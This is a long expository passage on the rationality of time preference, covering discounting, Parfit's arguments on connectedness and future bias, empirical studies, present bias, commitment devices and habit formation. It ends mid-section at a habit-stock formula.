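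Discounting also affects how the two Buttons' lives compare at the start. If each stage lasts sixteen years and we discount whole stages at 3 per cent a year, Forwards Button's life has a present value of 15.6 and Backwards Button's has 34.7. So pure time preference favours the falling life, whereas Velleman expects most people to prefer the rising one. The two attitudes are compatible, because the present value measures how much someone with that discount rate would care about his life at its start, not how good the life is for him, and it would change as he grew older.

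Samuelson made modest claims for his formula. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet 2021) shows that he was trying to measure the utility of income and used choices over time to do so. He called it completely arbitrary to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind. The sum requires that a person's satisfaction at each moment depend only on what she consumes then, much as the atomist claims that a moment's value depends only on that moment. Samuelson used "utility" to mean whatever people's choices maximise, and he wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

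The formula became a standard of rational choice largely because of the economist Robert Strotz. In 1955 he argued that people who discount at a constant rate will stick to their plans, while others will sometimes reverse them. (A later section covers present bias, which produces such reversals.) But his argument supports only a constant rate, which could still be high. Someone who cares half as much about each week as about the week before it satisfies the formula, yet will hardly care about next year. So the formula doesn't settle whether the young woman ought to discount her old age.

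### Why timing might not matter

Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter *as such* is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Many philosophers who disagree with him about other things accept this. Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible". John Rawls, a leading critic of Sidgwick's utilitarianism, described temporal neutrality as part of being rational. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observes that even people who deny that we should always do what is best for ourselves usually accept that we shouldn't care less about our further future simply because it is further away.

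The main argument against discounting one's own future is that a date is only a position in time. A toothache on Thursday hurts as much as the same toothache on Tuesday, so its date is no reason to mind it less. Parfit imagined a man called Proximus who cares more about the near future. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) describes him as wholeheartedly choosing intense pain later over mild pain now. Most people find this absurd, even if they have put off unpleasant things themselves.

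Neutralists also have an explanation of why people discount. Plato suggested that we confuse what is far off with what is small, and the economist Arthur Pigou blamed a "faulty telescopic faculty". If later pleasures only look smaller, as distant houses do, we should correct for the distance. This explanation is plausible for people who regret their choices afterwards, but less so for someone who knows exactly how good the later benefit will be and still prefers the earlier one, because she hasn't misjudged anything.

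Temporal neutrality, as Brink defines it, is compatible with the view that a life's shape matters, because it holds that the timing of a good matters only insofar as it affects the value of the life. If a life that improves over time is better, a woman who delays a pleasure to have such a life shows equal concern for all her years. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* treats neutrality more strictly, as a view that opponents of the shape hypothesis can hold but its defenders can't. Brink's definition seems better for discussing prudence, because it distinguishes a person who wants the best life from one who just wants things soon.

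### Paying oneself back

The argument that a date is only a position may also count against caring more about oneself, because being a particular person looks like a position too. If it is arbitrary to care more about a toothache because it is today's, a utilitarian will say it is just as arbitrary to care more about it because it is mine. Sidgwick saw the difficulty for egoists, who care only about their own good but care equally about every part of it. If an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, he must also let somebody ask why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future.

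Thomas Nagel compared a person's future self with other people to argue that we have reasons to help others just as we have reasons to provide for our own future. Parfit used the same comparison to defend the possibility that a person's reasons depend only on her present concerns. A defender of ordinary prudence has to explain why a person's reasons extend to her own future but not to other people.

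The traditional explanation appeals to compensation. If the young woman turns down the 4 units, she will get 5 back in old age, but if she gives them up so that her neighbour can have 5, she gets nothing back unless the neighbour returns the favour. Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism on the ground that a person whom others sacrifice for the general good has only one life and gets no greater good in return. Within one life, the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit, so compensation is automatic.

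One way to test this argument is to treat the woman at different ages as separate people. The woman of thirty then gives up the 4 units, the woman of seventy enjoys the 5, and the younger one gets no more in return than she would from helping her neighbour.

Brink replies that there is no good place to stop dividing a person into parts. A momentary slice of a person doesn't last long enough to carry out a plan or to receive anything later, so it makes no sense to talk of compensating it. Longer segments overlap. A woman's thirtieth year belongs to the stretch from twenty to forty, the one from thirty to seventy, and countless others, so we couldn't say which of them should be compensated for a sacrifice she makes that year. He also argues that many of the things people value, such as careers and other long projects, are possible only for beings that last. He answers the objection that the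 whole person isn't present when she decides by comparing her to a nation, which can act through deputies who represent citizens in other places. Her present self can likewise act on behalf of her whole life.

These are good reasons for thinking that the whole person acts and receives the compensation. But someone who discounts the future can agree without treating her present self as a separate agent. She can say that she is one person whose reasons depend on where she now stands in her life, just as the egoist's reasons depend on who he is. Whether she is compensated also depends on how units at different times are weighed. If units count equally whenever they come, 5 in old age obviously make up for 4 now, but the discounter denies that they count equally. The argument explains why it can be unfair to impose a burden on one person for the sake of another, when it isn't unfair for someone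 to bear a burden for her own sake. It is harder to see how it shows that she has to bear it.

Even someone who is impartial between the parts of her life may not have to maximise the total. Dennis McKerlie has explored the idea that a person should distribute good among the stages of her life as egalitarians want to distribute it among people. If the young woman accepts the trade, her remaining stages are worth 14, 15 and 15 instead of 10, 15 and 20. That is more equal, and the worst of them is better. So she could settle for a total of 51 instead of 52 without any bias towards the present. Brink acknowledges that impartiality does not require neutrality, but points out that it would still rule out ordinary discounting. An impartial person could not justify neglecting a wretched old age merely because it was far away.

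### Caring less about a distant self

Parfit's more famous argument, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starts from what links a person at different times. Psychological connectedness is the degree to which direct links hold, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. An adult is usually much more connected to herself last week than to herself at seven. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may have few direct links with herself at seven, but she is continuous with that girl if each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

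Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and psychological continuity both give a person reason for special concern about her future. Connectedness usually weakens over long periods, so he concluded that she can rationally care less about her distant future. This isn't pure time preference, because she discounts for weaker links and not for the passage of time. If an illness were about to destroy most of her memories and change her character, she could rationally be less concerned about her life next month than she would be about her life in forty years if she stayed much the same.

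On this argument, the relation between distant stages of a life is more like the relation between different people. Parfit himself compared it to the way most of us care more about close relatives than about remote ones. All the members of an extended family are equally relatives, but a cousin has a weaker claim to one's estate than one's children do. But if the old woman the young woman will become is somewhat like another person, taking 5 units from her to gain 4 starts to look unfair as well as unwise.

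Brink offers several replies.

- **Self-improvement.** An addict who gives up his addiction, or a neo-Nazi who becomes tolerant, may change a great deal. Parfit's argument seems to imply that they have less reason of self-interest to do so, because someone only weakly connected to them will benefit. But improving oneself is just what prudence recommends.
- **Guided change.** Connectedness doesn't require people to stay the same. If someone changes careers because she has reconsidered her priorities, the change itself links her earlier and later selves.
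- **Continuity.** Thomas Reid pointed out in the eighteenth century that identity is transitive. If the girl is the same person as the woman, and the woman is the same person as the old lady, then the girl is the same person as the old lady, whether or not the old lady remembers her. Direct connectedness isn't transitive but continuity is, so Brink thinks that a psychological theory of identity should rely on continuity, which doesn't weaken in the same way.
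- **Parts and wholes.** The question is how a whole person should treat the parts of her life, and each part is equally hers. To make the family analogy fit, we should ask how a family should share out something that belongs to all its members, and then equal shares seem right.

The reply about continuity shows that connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person, but Parfit's claim is about what gives her reason to care about her future, and he could accept that identity consists in something else. The point about guided change is good, although guiding a change doesn't restore forgotten experiences. Parfit could also say that the addict has less reason to reform than if he were going to stay more closely connected to the person who benefits, but still a very strong reason because the benefits are so large. But it is still odd for the depth of a reform to count against it.

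### Whether people discount in this way

Psychologists have tested whether people are more patient when they feel closer to their future selves. Hal Hershfield and his colleagues showed people pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and asked which pair best represented how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. Those who chose circles with more overlap were more willing to wait for larger sums of money, and tended to have saved more. These are correlations, and people with savings may find the future more pleasant to think about.

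Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky tried to change how connected people feel to their future selves. Students about to graduate read that graduation would either change their identities a great deal or leave the core of who they were the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait for a more valuable gift voucher.

These experiments fit the psychological part of Parfit's view, but they can't show that he was right about what is rational. Brink could say that they show why people neglect interests that are equally their own. Choices about money and vouchers are also poor evidence of pure time preference unless researchers rule out ordinary reasons for impatience, such as doubt about whether one will want the same things later.

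### Connections that fade at different rates

Ahmed accepts, for the sake of argument, that weaker connectedness could justify caring less about one's future, but he objects that it would justify the wrong kind of discounting. Different connections fade at different speeds. For example, people forget most of what they saw on an ordinary day long before their characters change. Similarly, a mixture of uranium and polonium decays more and more slowly, because the polonium decays quickly and leaves mainly uranium.

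In a deliberately unrealistic example, Alice's memories and character traits have equal weight. Each day she loses half of her present memories and a fifth of her present traits.

| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | Share of the previous day's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.3185 | 0.72 |

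If Alice's concern follows her connectedness, a delay from tomorrow to the next day matters more to her than an equal delay a day later. The same pattern holds with more realistic figures. If she loses a tenth of her memories and a hundredth of her traits each year, she will discount the coming year by 5.5 per cent, but the forty-first year from now by only 1.2 per cent.

Ahmed gives another numerical example, in which this kind of discounting leaves a person worse off. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday the wait from Wednesday to Thursday seems short, so a Thursday unit is worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit to her. She gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90. By Tuesday the same wait seems long, and a Thursday unit is worth only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit to her. She now gives up 40 units on Thursday for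 10 more on Wednesday, and ends up with 50 on each day. Both trades seemed good to her when she made them, but she now has 10 fewer units on each day than she first expected.

Considering continuity doesn't solve the problem. If Alice gives continuity a fixed weight alongside connectedness, it acts like a connection that never fades, so her discount rate still falls with distance into the future. If she cares only about continuity and is certain that it will last, she has no reason to discount at all.

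Alice could avoid the loss by growing more patient as she gets older, at the rate needed to keep her plans stable. Ahmed objects that her concern would then depend on the date as well as on how closely she is connected to her future self, and Parfit's argument gives her no reason to accept that. A defender of Parfit might do better to question whether the loss is irrational. If Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice have different concerns because they stand in different relations to Thursday's Alice, they resemble two people who each bargain sensibly and end up worse off together. This answer is possible, but it gives up the idea that Parfitian discounting is a good way for one person to run her life.

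### Whether uneven discounting is a mistake

Callender defends people who discount at an uneven rate. A common pattern is to prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Economists often take this to show that people will reverse their plans. Callender points out that someone who has both preferences today hasn't changed her mind. We can infer a reversal only if she will be just as impatient a year from now as she is today. Ahmed's argument about Alice depends on the same assumption.

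Callender cites evidence that people often don't meet this condition. In a study in rural Nigeria, Janssens and colleagues asked people on two occasions to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. About 43 per cent changed their ranking of the same rewards, but only about half of these had shown the uneven pattern of discounting. Those who changed their minds without having shown it tended to be short of cash after unexpected falls in income, so it was hardly irrational of them to want money sooner than they had planned.

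Callender thinks the best argument for discounting the future at a constant rate combines two requirements. People shouldn't reverse their preferences merely because time has passed, and their preferences shouldn't depend on the calendar date. Together these rule out uneven discounting. But he thinks the argument fails and that uneven discounting is often rational. He suggests understanding discounting over time like discounting over distance, which has no single correct rate.

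His examples give little support to pure time preference, though. A person who has lost her income needs money more today, and neutralists already accept that as a good reason to want it sooner. The economist Irving Fisher likewise called impatience "partly rational" when poverty makes present needs more pressing. If most impatience has causes like these, neutralists have fewer people to criticise, but they can still say that the young woman is wrong if she wants the 4 units only because they come first. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view of which attitudes to time are rational. Neutralists share this difficulty with their opponents, since calling a preference for the near future arbitrary convinces only those who already think that nearness is no reason to care more.

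### Prudence as care for a whole life

Velleman thinks both sides misdescribe imprudence. In *Well-Being and Time*, he suggests that an imprudent person may be too concerned with momentary goods altogether, rather than giving too much weight to those close to her, as the traditional account holds. He suggests that prudence is an appreciation of the value of a good life. Someone could weigh today's pleasures fairly against tomorrow's and still be imprudent, if she never asked what kind of life they would add up to.

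On this account, we can't judge the young woman's trade from the numbers alone. If the 4 units come from starting work on her school while she has the energy, and the 5 from a more comfortable retirement, accepting the trade may give her a better life and so be prudent. If the 4 units come from a more expensive flat, the trade probably doesn't improve the story of her life, and Velleman would have no special reason to defend her. Brink could agree with both verdicts, because his version of neutrality lets timing matter when it affects the value of the life.

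Velleman's account is less convincing about ordinary imprudence. A man who won't go to the dentist cares too little about the pain he will feel next year. He doesn't seem to care too much about momentary goods in general, and a painful abscess may make no difference to the story of his life. Velleman could say that avoidable suffering makes most lives worse, but the man's fault would still be that he gave next year's pain too little weight.

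An unexpected advantage of Velleman's account is that pure time preference can't apply to the value of a life as a whole. A woman can discount next year's pleasure because it is a year away, but on this view the value of her whole life doesn't belong to any particular date, so she can't discount it for being distant. She may still care more about this evening than about her life as a whole, but nearness alone wouldn't explain why.

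## Caring more about the future than the past

Temporal neutrality covers the past as well as the future. If Tuesday's toothache is no worse than Thursday's, a neutral person should mind the two equally, even on Wednesday, when one is over and the other is still to come. Hardly anyone does. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has gone for a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs his cooperation. Afterwards a drug makes patients forget the last few hours, so he doesn't know whether he has had the operation yet. His nurse knows that he is one of two patients, but not which. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit hopes that he suffered yesterday, and he thinks most people would hope the same.

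This preference is an example of future bias, which means preferring pains to be past and pleasures to be future, even when that makes the total worse. Here it means nine more hours of pain. On the additive view, the patient who suffered for ten hours has the worse life, other things being equal, and most holists would agree, since a forgotten day of agony is unlikely to improve anyone's life story. Parfit can accept this and still hope to be that patient. His preference is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks a rational person always wants whatever makes her own life go best. Future bias also bears on the appeal of rising lives. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* explains this appeal partly by our wish to have bad things behind us.

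Parfit includes the amnesia to keep the comparison fair. We can have painful memories of past pain but not of future pain, so he removes the memories and leaves only a belief about the pain and an ability to imagine it. In another version, he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and is finished, or he had two hours and has one more to come, and he would prefer the first.

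### Arguments that the bias is irrational

Most philosophers who reject a bias towards the near future see nothing wrong with future bias. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that anyone who rejects the first should also reject the second. If a pain's date is no reason to mind it less, it is hard to see why we should mind it less because it is over. One could answer that past and future differ more deeply than near and far, but then one has to say what the difference is and why it matters.

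Greene and Sullivan also argue that future-biased people will act irrationally to avoid regrets they can foresee. Suppose a woman can have an excellent dinner on Monday or an ordinary one on Friday. If she chooses Monday, she will spend the rest of the week wishing she still had a dinner to look forward to, so she might choose the worse dinner to avoid that regret. But if she chooses Friday, she will spend Monday evening wishing she were at the better one. Her regrets change from day to day, and some are stronger than others, so a wish to avoid regret doesn't clearly commit her to the worse choice.

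*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) gives a more precise argument, about a patient who is both risk-averse and future-biased. When she faces two equally likely outcomes, she will accept a slightly worse average in return for a smaller gap between them, as people do when they buy fire insurance. On Monday she learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery and will forget each operation afterwards. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and each works only if she takes it the day it is offered.

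| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Pain on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill on Thursday's pain | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill on Thursday's pain | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Total without pills | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Total with both pills | 5 hours 1 minute | 3 hours 1 minute |

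On Monday all the pain lies ahead, so she fears the early course. The first pill reduces the difference in pain between the two courses from two hours to one, and adds only a minute to her expected pain. Dougherty stipulates that she thinks the reduction is worth the extra minute.

When she wakes on Wednesday, she can't tell whether she has had an operation. She no longer cares about any pain she had on Tuesday, so she now hopes she is on the early course. That would leave her with 31 minutes of pain still to come, compared with 3 hours and 31 minutes on the late course. The second pill reduces this difference from three hours to two without changing the average, so she takes it too. Whichever course she is on, she ends up with one more minute of pain than if she had taken neither pill, and she gains nothing in return.

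Knowing the whole plan in advance doesn't help her. On Wednesday she can't undo Monday's pill by refusing the second one, and refusing would leave her with a gamble she dislikes. Each day she prefers to take that day's pill, whether or not she takes the other. Her position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is better for them and both end up worse off. The example assumes that she ignores past pain, but if she gave it some weight, though less than future pain, we could adjust the figures to get the same result.

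Parfit considered the suggestion that, because we can't change the past, future bias never makes us act against our own interests. Dougherty's patient seems to be a counterexample. Parfit also points out that an attitude can be bad for us without being irrational, as grief can. That reply is less effective here, because the patient is worse off by her own standards. On both Monday and Wednesday, she would prefer taking neither pill to taking both.

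Even so, we could say that risk aversion is irrational instead of future bias, or that only the combination is. We could also blame the patient's inability to bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill. Dougherty hesitantly rejects future bias. He thinks of a person as one agent who lasts through time and should act cohesively on preferences she endorses. Someone who is liberal at twenty and conservative at fifty has given up her earlier preferences, but on Wednesday the patient still endorses her Monday preferences as the right ones to have on a Monday. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) agrees that the combination is irrational, but denies that this makes either preference irrational by itself. That seems right about the pill case, which shows only that we must reject something. Dougherty needs his view about agents to show that it should be future bias.

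In a later paper, *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty argues, without relying on the pill case, that we should trade pains and pleasures against other goods at the same rate whether those pains and pleasures are past or future. If an hour of future pain is as bad for someone as losing $100, an hour of past pain should be too. Some defenders of future bias reply that a fixed rate is appropriate for our actions but needn't govern our hopes. They can fault the patient for taking the pills and still say that Parfit was right to hope his operation was over.

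### Defending relief

The most obvious defence of caring more about the future is that we can act only on the future. But we dread even pains we can do nothing about. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon would feel differently if they had done so yesterday instead. A defender could answer that an attitude needs only to be useful in general, and that worrying about past pains would distract us from future ones we can avoid. Parfit replies that this would also justify a bias towards the near future, since we have less time to do anything about a pain that is close.

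Usefulness may explain why people have the bias, but it doesn't show that relief is appropriate. *Future bias in action* notes that the philosopher Arthur Prior drew attention in 1959 to how such attitudes depend on time. We feel dread when a pain is coming and relief when it is over, and it would be odd to swap them. To test whether we are right to find this odd, Parfit imagines a man called Timeless, who learns that his ten-hour operation was yesterday and is as gloomy as if it were this afternoon. Timeless says he has no reason to be pleased, because the ordeal was just as long and just as much a part of his life. Most people think he is missing something, but it is hard to tell him what, because saying that the pain is over only repeats that it is in the past.

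A defender of the bias towards the future might say that it needs no further explanation, because anyone with a point of view in time has to care differently about what is present, past and future. Nobody thinks it irrational to mind agony more while it is happening, although strict neutrality would seem to forbid it. On this view, future pains matter because they will one day be present, and past pains never will be again. But Timeless can reply that past pains *were* present. To answer him, we seem to need the idea that time really passes, so that the present is always moving towards future pains and away from past ones. Many philosophers think the passage of time is an illusion. Parfit leaves that question open, but points out that even if time does pass, it isn't obvious why that should make past pains unimportant. He allows that this may be a basic truth that needs no argument.

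The bias also has drawbacks outside hospitals. Parfit thinks we would be happier without it, because as we grew older we would have less to look forward to but more to look back on. At the start of his last stage, Backwards Button has 50 units behind him and 2 ahead. If he felt about the past as Timeless does, he could enjoy looking back on those 50 units as much as a newborn with adult understanding would enjoy looking forward to them. People who enjoy making plans would gain less from losing the bias. Parfit doesn't think this makes the bias irrational, only that it would be better not to have it.

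### Other people, achievements and disgrace

Parfit's strongest evidence against the idea that past pains don't matter comes from how we feel about other people. He imagines living in exile and hearing that his dying mother faces months of pain that no drug can relieve. The next day he learns that she has already suffered through those months and died. He would be almost as distressed. Yet if someone reminded him of a month of agony he himself had ten years ago, he would feel completely indifferent, as long as the memory wasn't painful.

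One explanation is that when we think about people we love, at least after they die, we ask how their lives went, but when we think about our own pains, we ask what is still to come. If so, the bias is part of how a person sees her own life while she is living it.

Parfit also exempts events that give us pride or shame. A scientist would presumably rather have made two discoveries already than be about to make one. Caspar Hare, who defends future bias about pains, says he wouldn't care whether his wife had already been unfaithful or was about to be, if one or the other was certain. Critics such as Brink and Dougherty take these exceptions as a sign that the bias is arbitrary. They argue that if timing mattered rationally, it should matter for other people and other goods too.

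### What people prefer when researchers ask them

These arguments rely on what philosophers think most people would feel. In *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton tested these assumptions with 813 Americans recruited online. Each read one version of a story about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage, and imagined either themselves or a man called Freddie as the astronaut. In some versions, the ship's food dispenser serves the astronaut's favourite or most disliked meal on a single day, and the astronaut wakes up unsure whether that day has passed. In others, people on Earth award the astronaut a community prize, or release embarrassing photographs, at some point in the ten years, and no news can ever reach the ship.

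Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would prefer to learn that the event was yesterday or tomorrow. In the table, 4 means no preference on average, and higher scores mean more future bias. The researchers then repeated the Freddie versions with 353 new people.

| | Oneself | Freddie | Freddie, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 5.76 | 4.87 | 4.99 |
| Prize or photographs | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.36 |

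Most people were future-biased about both their own meals and Freddie's. They were about evenly divided over the photographs. Most weren't future-biased about the prize in the original study, but more of them wanted it to be in the past than had no preference. So the bias was weaker for Freddie's meals and for events that the astronaut wouldn't experience, but neutral people weren't a majority in any version. This weakens the critics' argument, which depends on the bias disappearing in these cases.

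It is less clear that the results count against Parfit. Freddie is alive and would presumably like his bad meal to be over, and people may have imagined themselves in his place. Parfit thought he would be less concerned for his mother if she had survived and no longer minded what she had been through. In an earlier study by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, people asked for 60 per cent more money for boring work they had yet to do than for the same work already done, but recommended the same pay for a randomly chosen stranger in both cases. The prize is also a poor test of achievement, since the astronaut had presumably done the community service before leaving and only the date of the award varied.

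Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020), in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, asked simpler questions of 39 adults and 116 children aged 4 to 11. In one example, participants were asked whether they would rather be Annie, who had a painful injection yesterday, or Betty, who will have one tomorrow. The questions about pleasure used events such as a free restaurant meal for the adults, and cake or a bouncy castle for the children.

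| Age | Preferred pleasure in the future | Preferred pain in the past |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 33% | 57% |
| 7–8 | 83% | 79% |
| 9–10 | 83% | 89% |
| 10–11 | 100% | 94% |
| Adults | 92% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 17 to 39 answers, but the pattern from age seven is clear. The youngest children's answers about pain were no better than chance here. Lee and colleagues worried that parts of the task had been hard for them, and concluded from their experiments as a whole that young children prefer both their pain and their pleasure to be past. Young children are still learning how events are ordered in time, so this may reflect their grasp of the question more than a natural preference for past treats.

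All of these choices were between events of equal size, so a slight preference could settle them. Parfit's patient prefers ten hours of past pain to one hour of future pain. When Lee and colleagues made the past pain or pleasure larger than the future one, adults and older children typically abandoned their preference at the first opportunity. But Greene, Latham and colleagues say in *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?* that research shows people prefer more past pain to less future pain, and Wheeler found in a University of Chicago dissertation that people would accept additional past pain to avoid future pain.

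Lee and colleagues' wording may explain part of the difference. They asked people whether they would rather be Annie or Betty, which prompts them to compare two lives from outside, where the total is easier to see. Their stories also involved no amnesia, so a larger past pain might leave worse memories. One adult said of a past pleasure that Annie "can enjoy the memory and share her experience with others today".

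*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* takes the results from both groups as evidence against Sullivan's claim that we give past pains and pleasures no weight. If people do give them some weight, though less than future ones, their attitude is awkward for both sides. Neutralists think past pain should count fully. The defence based on the passage of time seems to imply that it should count for nothing because, as Parfit says, a pain that is past is completely past.

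## Impatient choices, self-control and habit

Dougherty's patient wants one thing on Monday and another on Wednesday, although she has learned nothing new in between. Ordinary people do something similar when they resolve to start saving next month and then put it off again when next month comes. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone makes the best plan she can and then abandons it, even though everything has turned out as she expected. She will probably make the same plan again tomorrow, so her values haven't changed in any lasting way.

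### Plans that people don't keep

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it. He distinguished two reasons for caring more or less about a future pleasure. You may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is your birthday, and that reason stays the same as the day approaches. But if you care less about the champagne because it is months away, you will care more as the day gets closer, and the plan that seemed best in January may seem wrong in September.

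Discounting at a constant rate prevents such reversals, because the weight a person gives 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1956 as in 1957. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close in time, and that parents teach them to behave more consistently. He noticed that people rarely plan to begin austerity immediately. The US Army of his time gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which he thought attracted men who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to begin service right away.

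Economists now usually describe this pattern with the beta-delta formula, which the economist David Laibson made popular in the 1990s:

U = u(0) + β × [δ × u(1) + δ² × u(2) + … + δⁿ × u(n)]

δ (delta) discounts the future at a steady rate, as d does in Samuelson's formula. β (beta) is an extra weight on everything in the future. If β is 1, the formula is the same as Samuelson's. If β is less than 1, the person has a present bias.

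Suppose β is 0.7, there is no other discounting, and a woman can have either 100 units of well-being on day 30 or 110 on day 31.

| When she compares them | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 70 | 77 | Wait for the 110 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 77 | Take the 100 |

The formula gives full weight to whichever day is today, so it assumes that she will be just as impatient on day 30 as on day 0, which Callender questioned. The young woman on Forwards Button's path would be in the same position. With a β of 0.7, she counts 5 units in old age as 3.5, so she takes the 4 now. As a child she would have counted the 4 as 2.8 and the 5 as 3.5, and planned to wait.

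### Whether it helps to see the reversal coming

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, call present-biased people naive if they expect to keep their plans, and sophisticated if they foresee that they won't. Suppose people of both kinds have to do an unpleasant job once, between Monday and Thursday. It costs 10 units of well-being on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 15 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. Each also has a bottle of wine that is worth 10 on Monday, 13 on Tuesday, 17 on Wednesday and 23 on Thursday. With a β of 0.7, they behave like this:

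| | Unpleasant job | Bottle of wine |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Monday, costing 10 | Thursday, worth 23 |
| Sophisticated | Tuesday, costing 12 | Monday, worth 10 |
| Naive | Thursday, costing 20 | Wednesday, worth 17 |

On Monday the naive person compares a cost of 10 now with a cost of 12 tomorrow, which she counts as 8.4, so she puts the job off. She does the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. The sophisticated person knows that if she hasn't done the job by Tuesday, she will leave it until Thursday, so she does it on Tuesday.

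In the wine example, foresight leads to a worse result. The sophisticated person knows that on Wednesday she would drink the wine rather than wait. On Tuesday she would therefore be choosing between 13 now and 17 the next day, which she would count as 11.9, so she would drink it then. She reasons the same way on Monday and opens the bottle. The naive person gets more out of the wine because she wrongly believes she will hold out until Thursday. The teaching website Living Economics applies the same reasoning to addiction. A smoker who knows that quitting will be no easier tomorrow has a reason to quit today, but someone who is sure he will eventually become addicted may see no point in holding out.

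### Commitment devices

A commitment device removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Strotz took his epigraph from the lines in the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz admitted to using a commitment device himself. He had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

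A sophisticated woman facing the choice between 100 and 110 knows on day 0 that she will take the 100 unless something stops her. On day 0 the 100 is worth 70 to her and the 110 is worth 77, so she would give up as much as 7 units that day to lock in the 110. A naive woman would give up nothing, because she expects to choose the 110 anyway. Laibson (2018) writes that naive people prefer freedom and would bind themselves only if they got something in return.

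Restricting a naive person's choices can still help her, but someone else usually has to do it. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) discusses teachers who ban laptops from their classrooms. Seating laptop users together could keep their screens from distracting other students, so the remaining reason for a ban is to protect the users from themselves.

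People who are only partly aware of their bias can do worse with a commitment device than without one. Suppose the woman thinks her β is 0.85 when it is really 0.7. She expects to count the 110 as 93.5, so she signs a contract that fines her 10 units on the spot if she takes the 100. On day 30 she counts the 110 as 77, so she takes the 100, pays the fine, and ends up with 90. A fine of more than 23 would have made her wait. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that people often choose the wrong contract in this way.

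Economists often treat demand for commitment as evidence that people foresee that their preferences will reverse, but people may also sign up by mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts for going to the gym. Many accepted, and they exercised more, but their choices partly reflected mistaken beliefs and inconsistent judgments of what the contracts were worth to them. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since people who don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise have good reason to keep their options open.

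### How strong present bias is

In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined the results of 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated the present-bias parameter β at 0.938 for money (confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was weaker for effort than for things people consume.

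The woman choosing between 100 and 110 would act differently under these two figures. With a β of 0.938, she would count the 110 as 103 on day 30 and wait for it as planned. With a β of 0.75, she would count it as 82.5 and take the 100.

The figure for money is probably a poor guide to how people treat pleasures, because someone who receives $100 today doesn't have to enjoy it today. *Temptation* (2024) notes that payments may not capture the enjoyment people get from spending, unless those people are short of cash. That may help explain why Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. Their measures also predicted drinking and school performance.

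Even for other rewards, estimates vary a lot around the average. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a reward between two dates, and found that they differed widely between studies. After correction for selective reporting, the average for effort was between 0.90 and 0.99, well above the 0.750 for non-monetary rewards in general.

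β is also hard to infer from what people do outside experiments. Someone who finishes a task just before the deadline may be present-biased, or it may have been more convenient for her to do it then. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives an example in which a person with no present bias behaves almost exactly like one whose β is 0.7, because the task is not equally burdensome for them. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) concludes that researchers can estimate the product of β and δ precisely, but not each one separately.

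### How habits build up

So far each choice has left later temptations unchanged. With cigarettes or social media, past use also increases the pull of present use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, represent this with a habit stock s, which depends on earlier use x:

s(t + 1) = ρ × [s(t) + x(t)]

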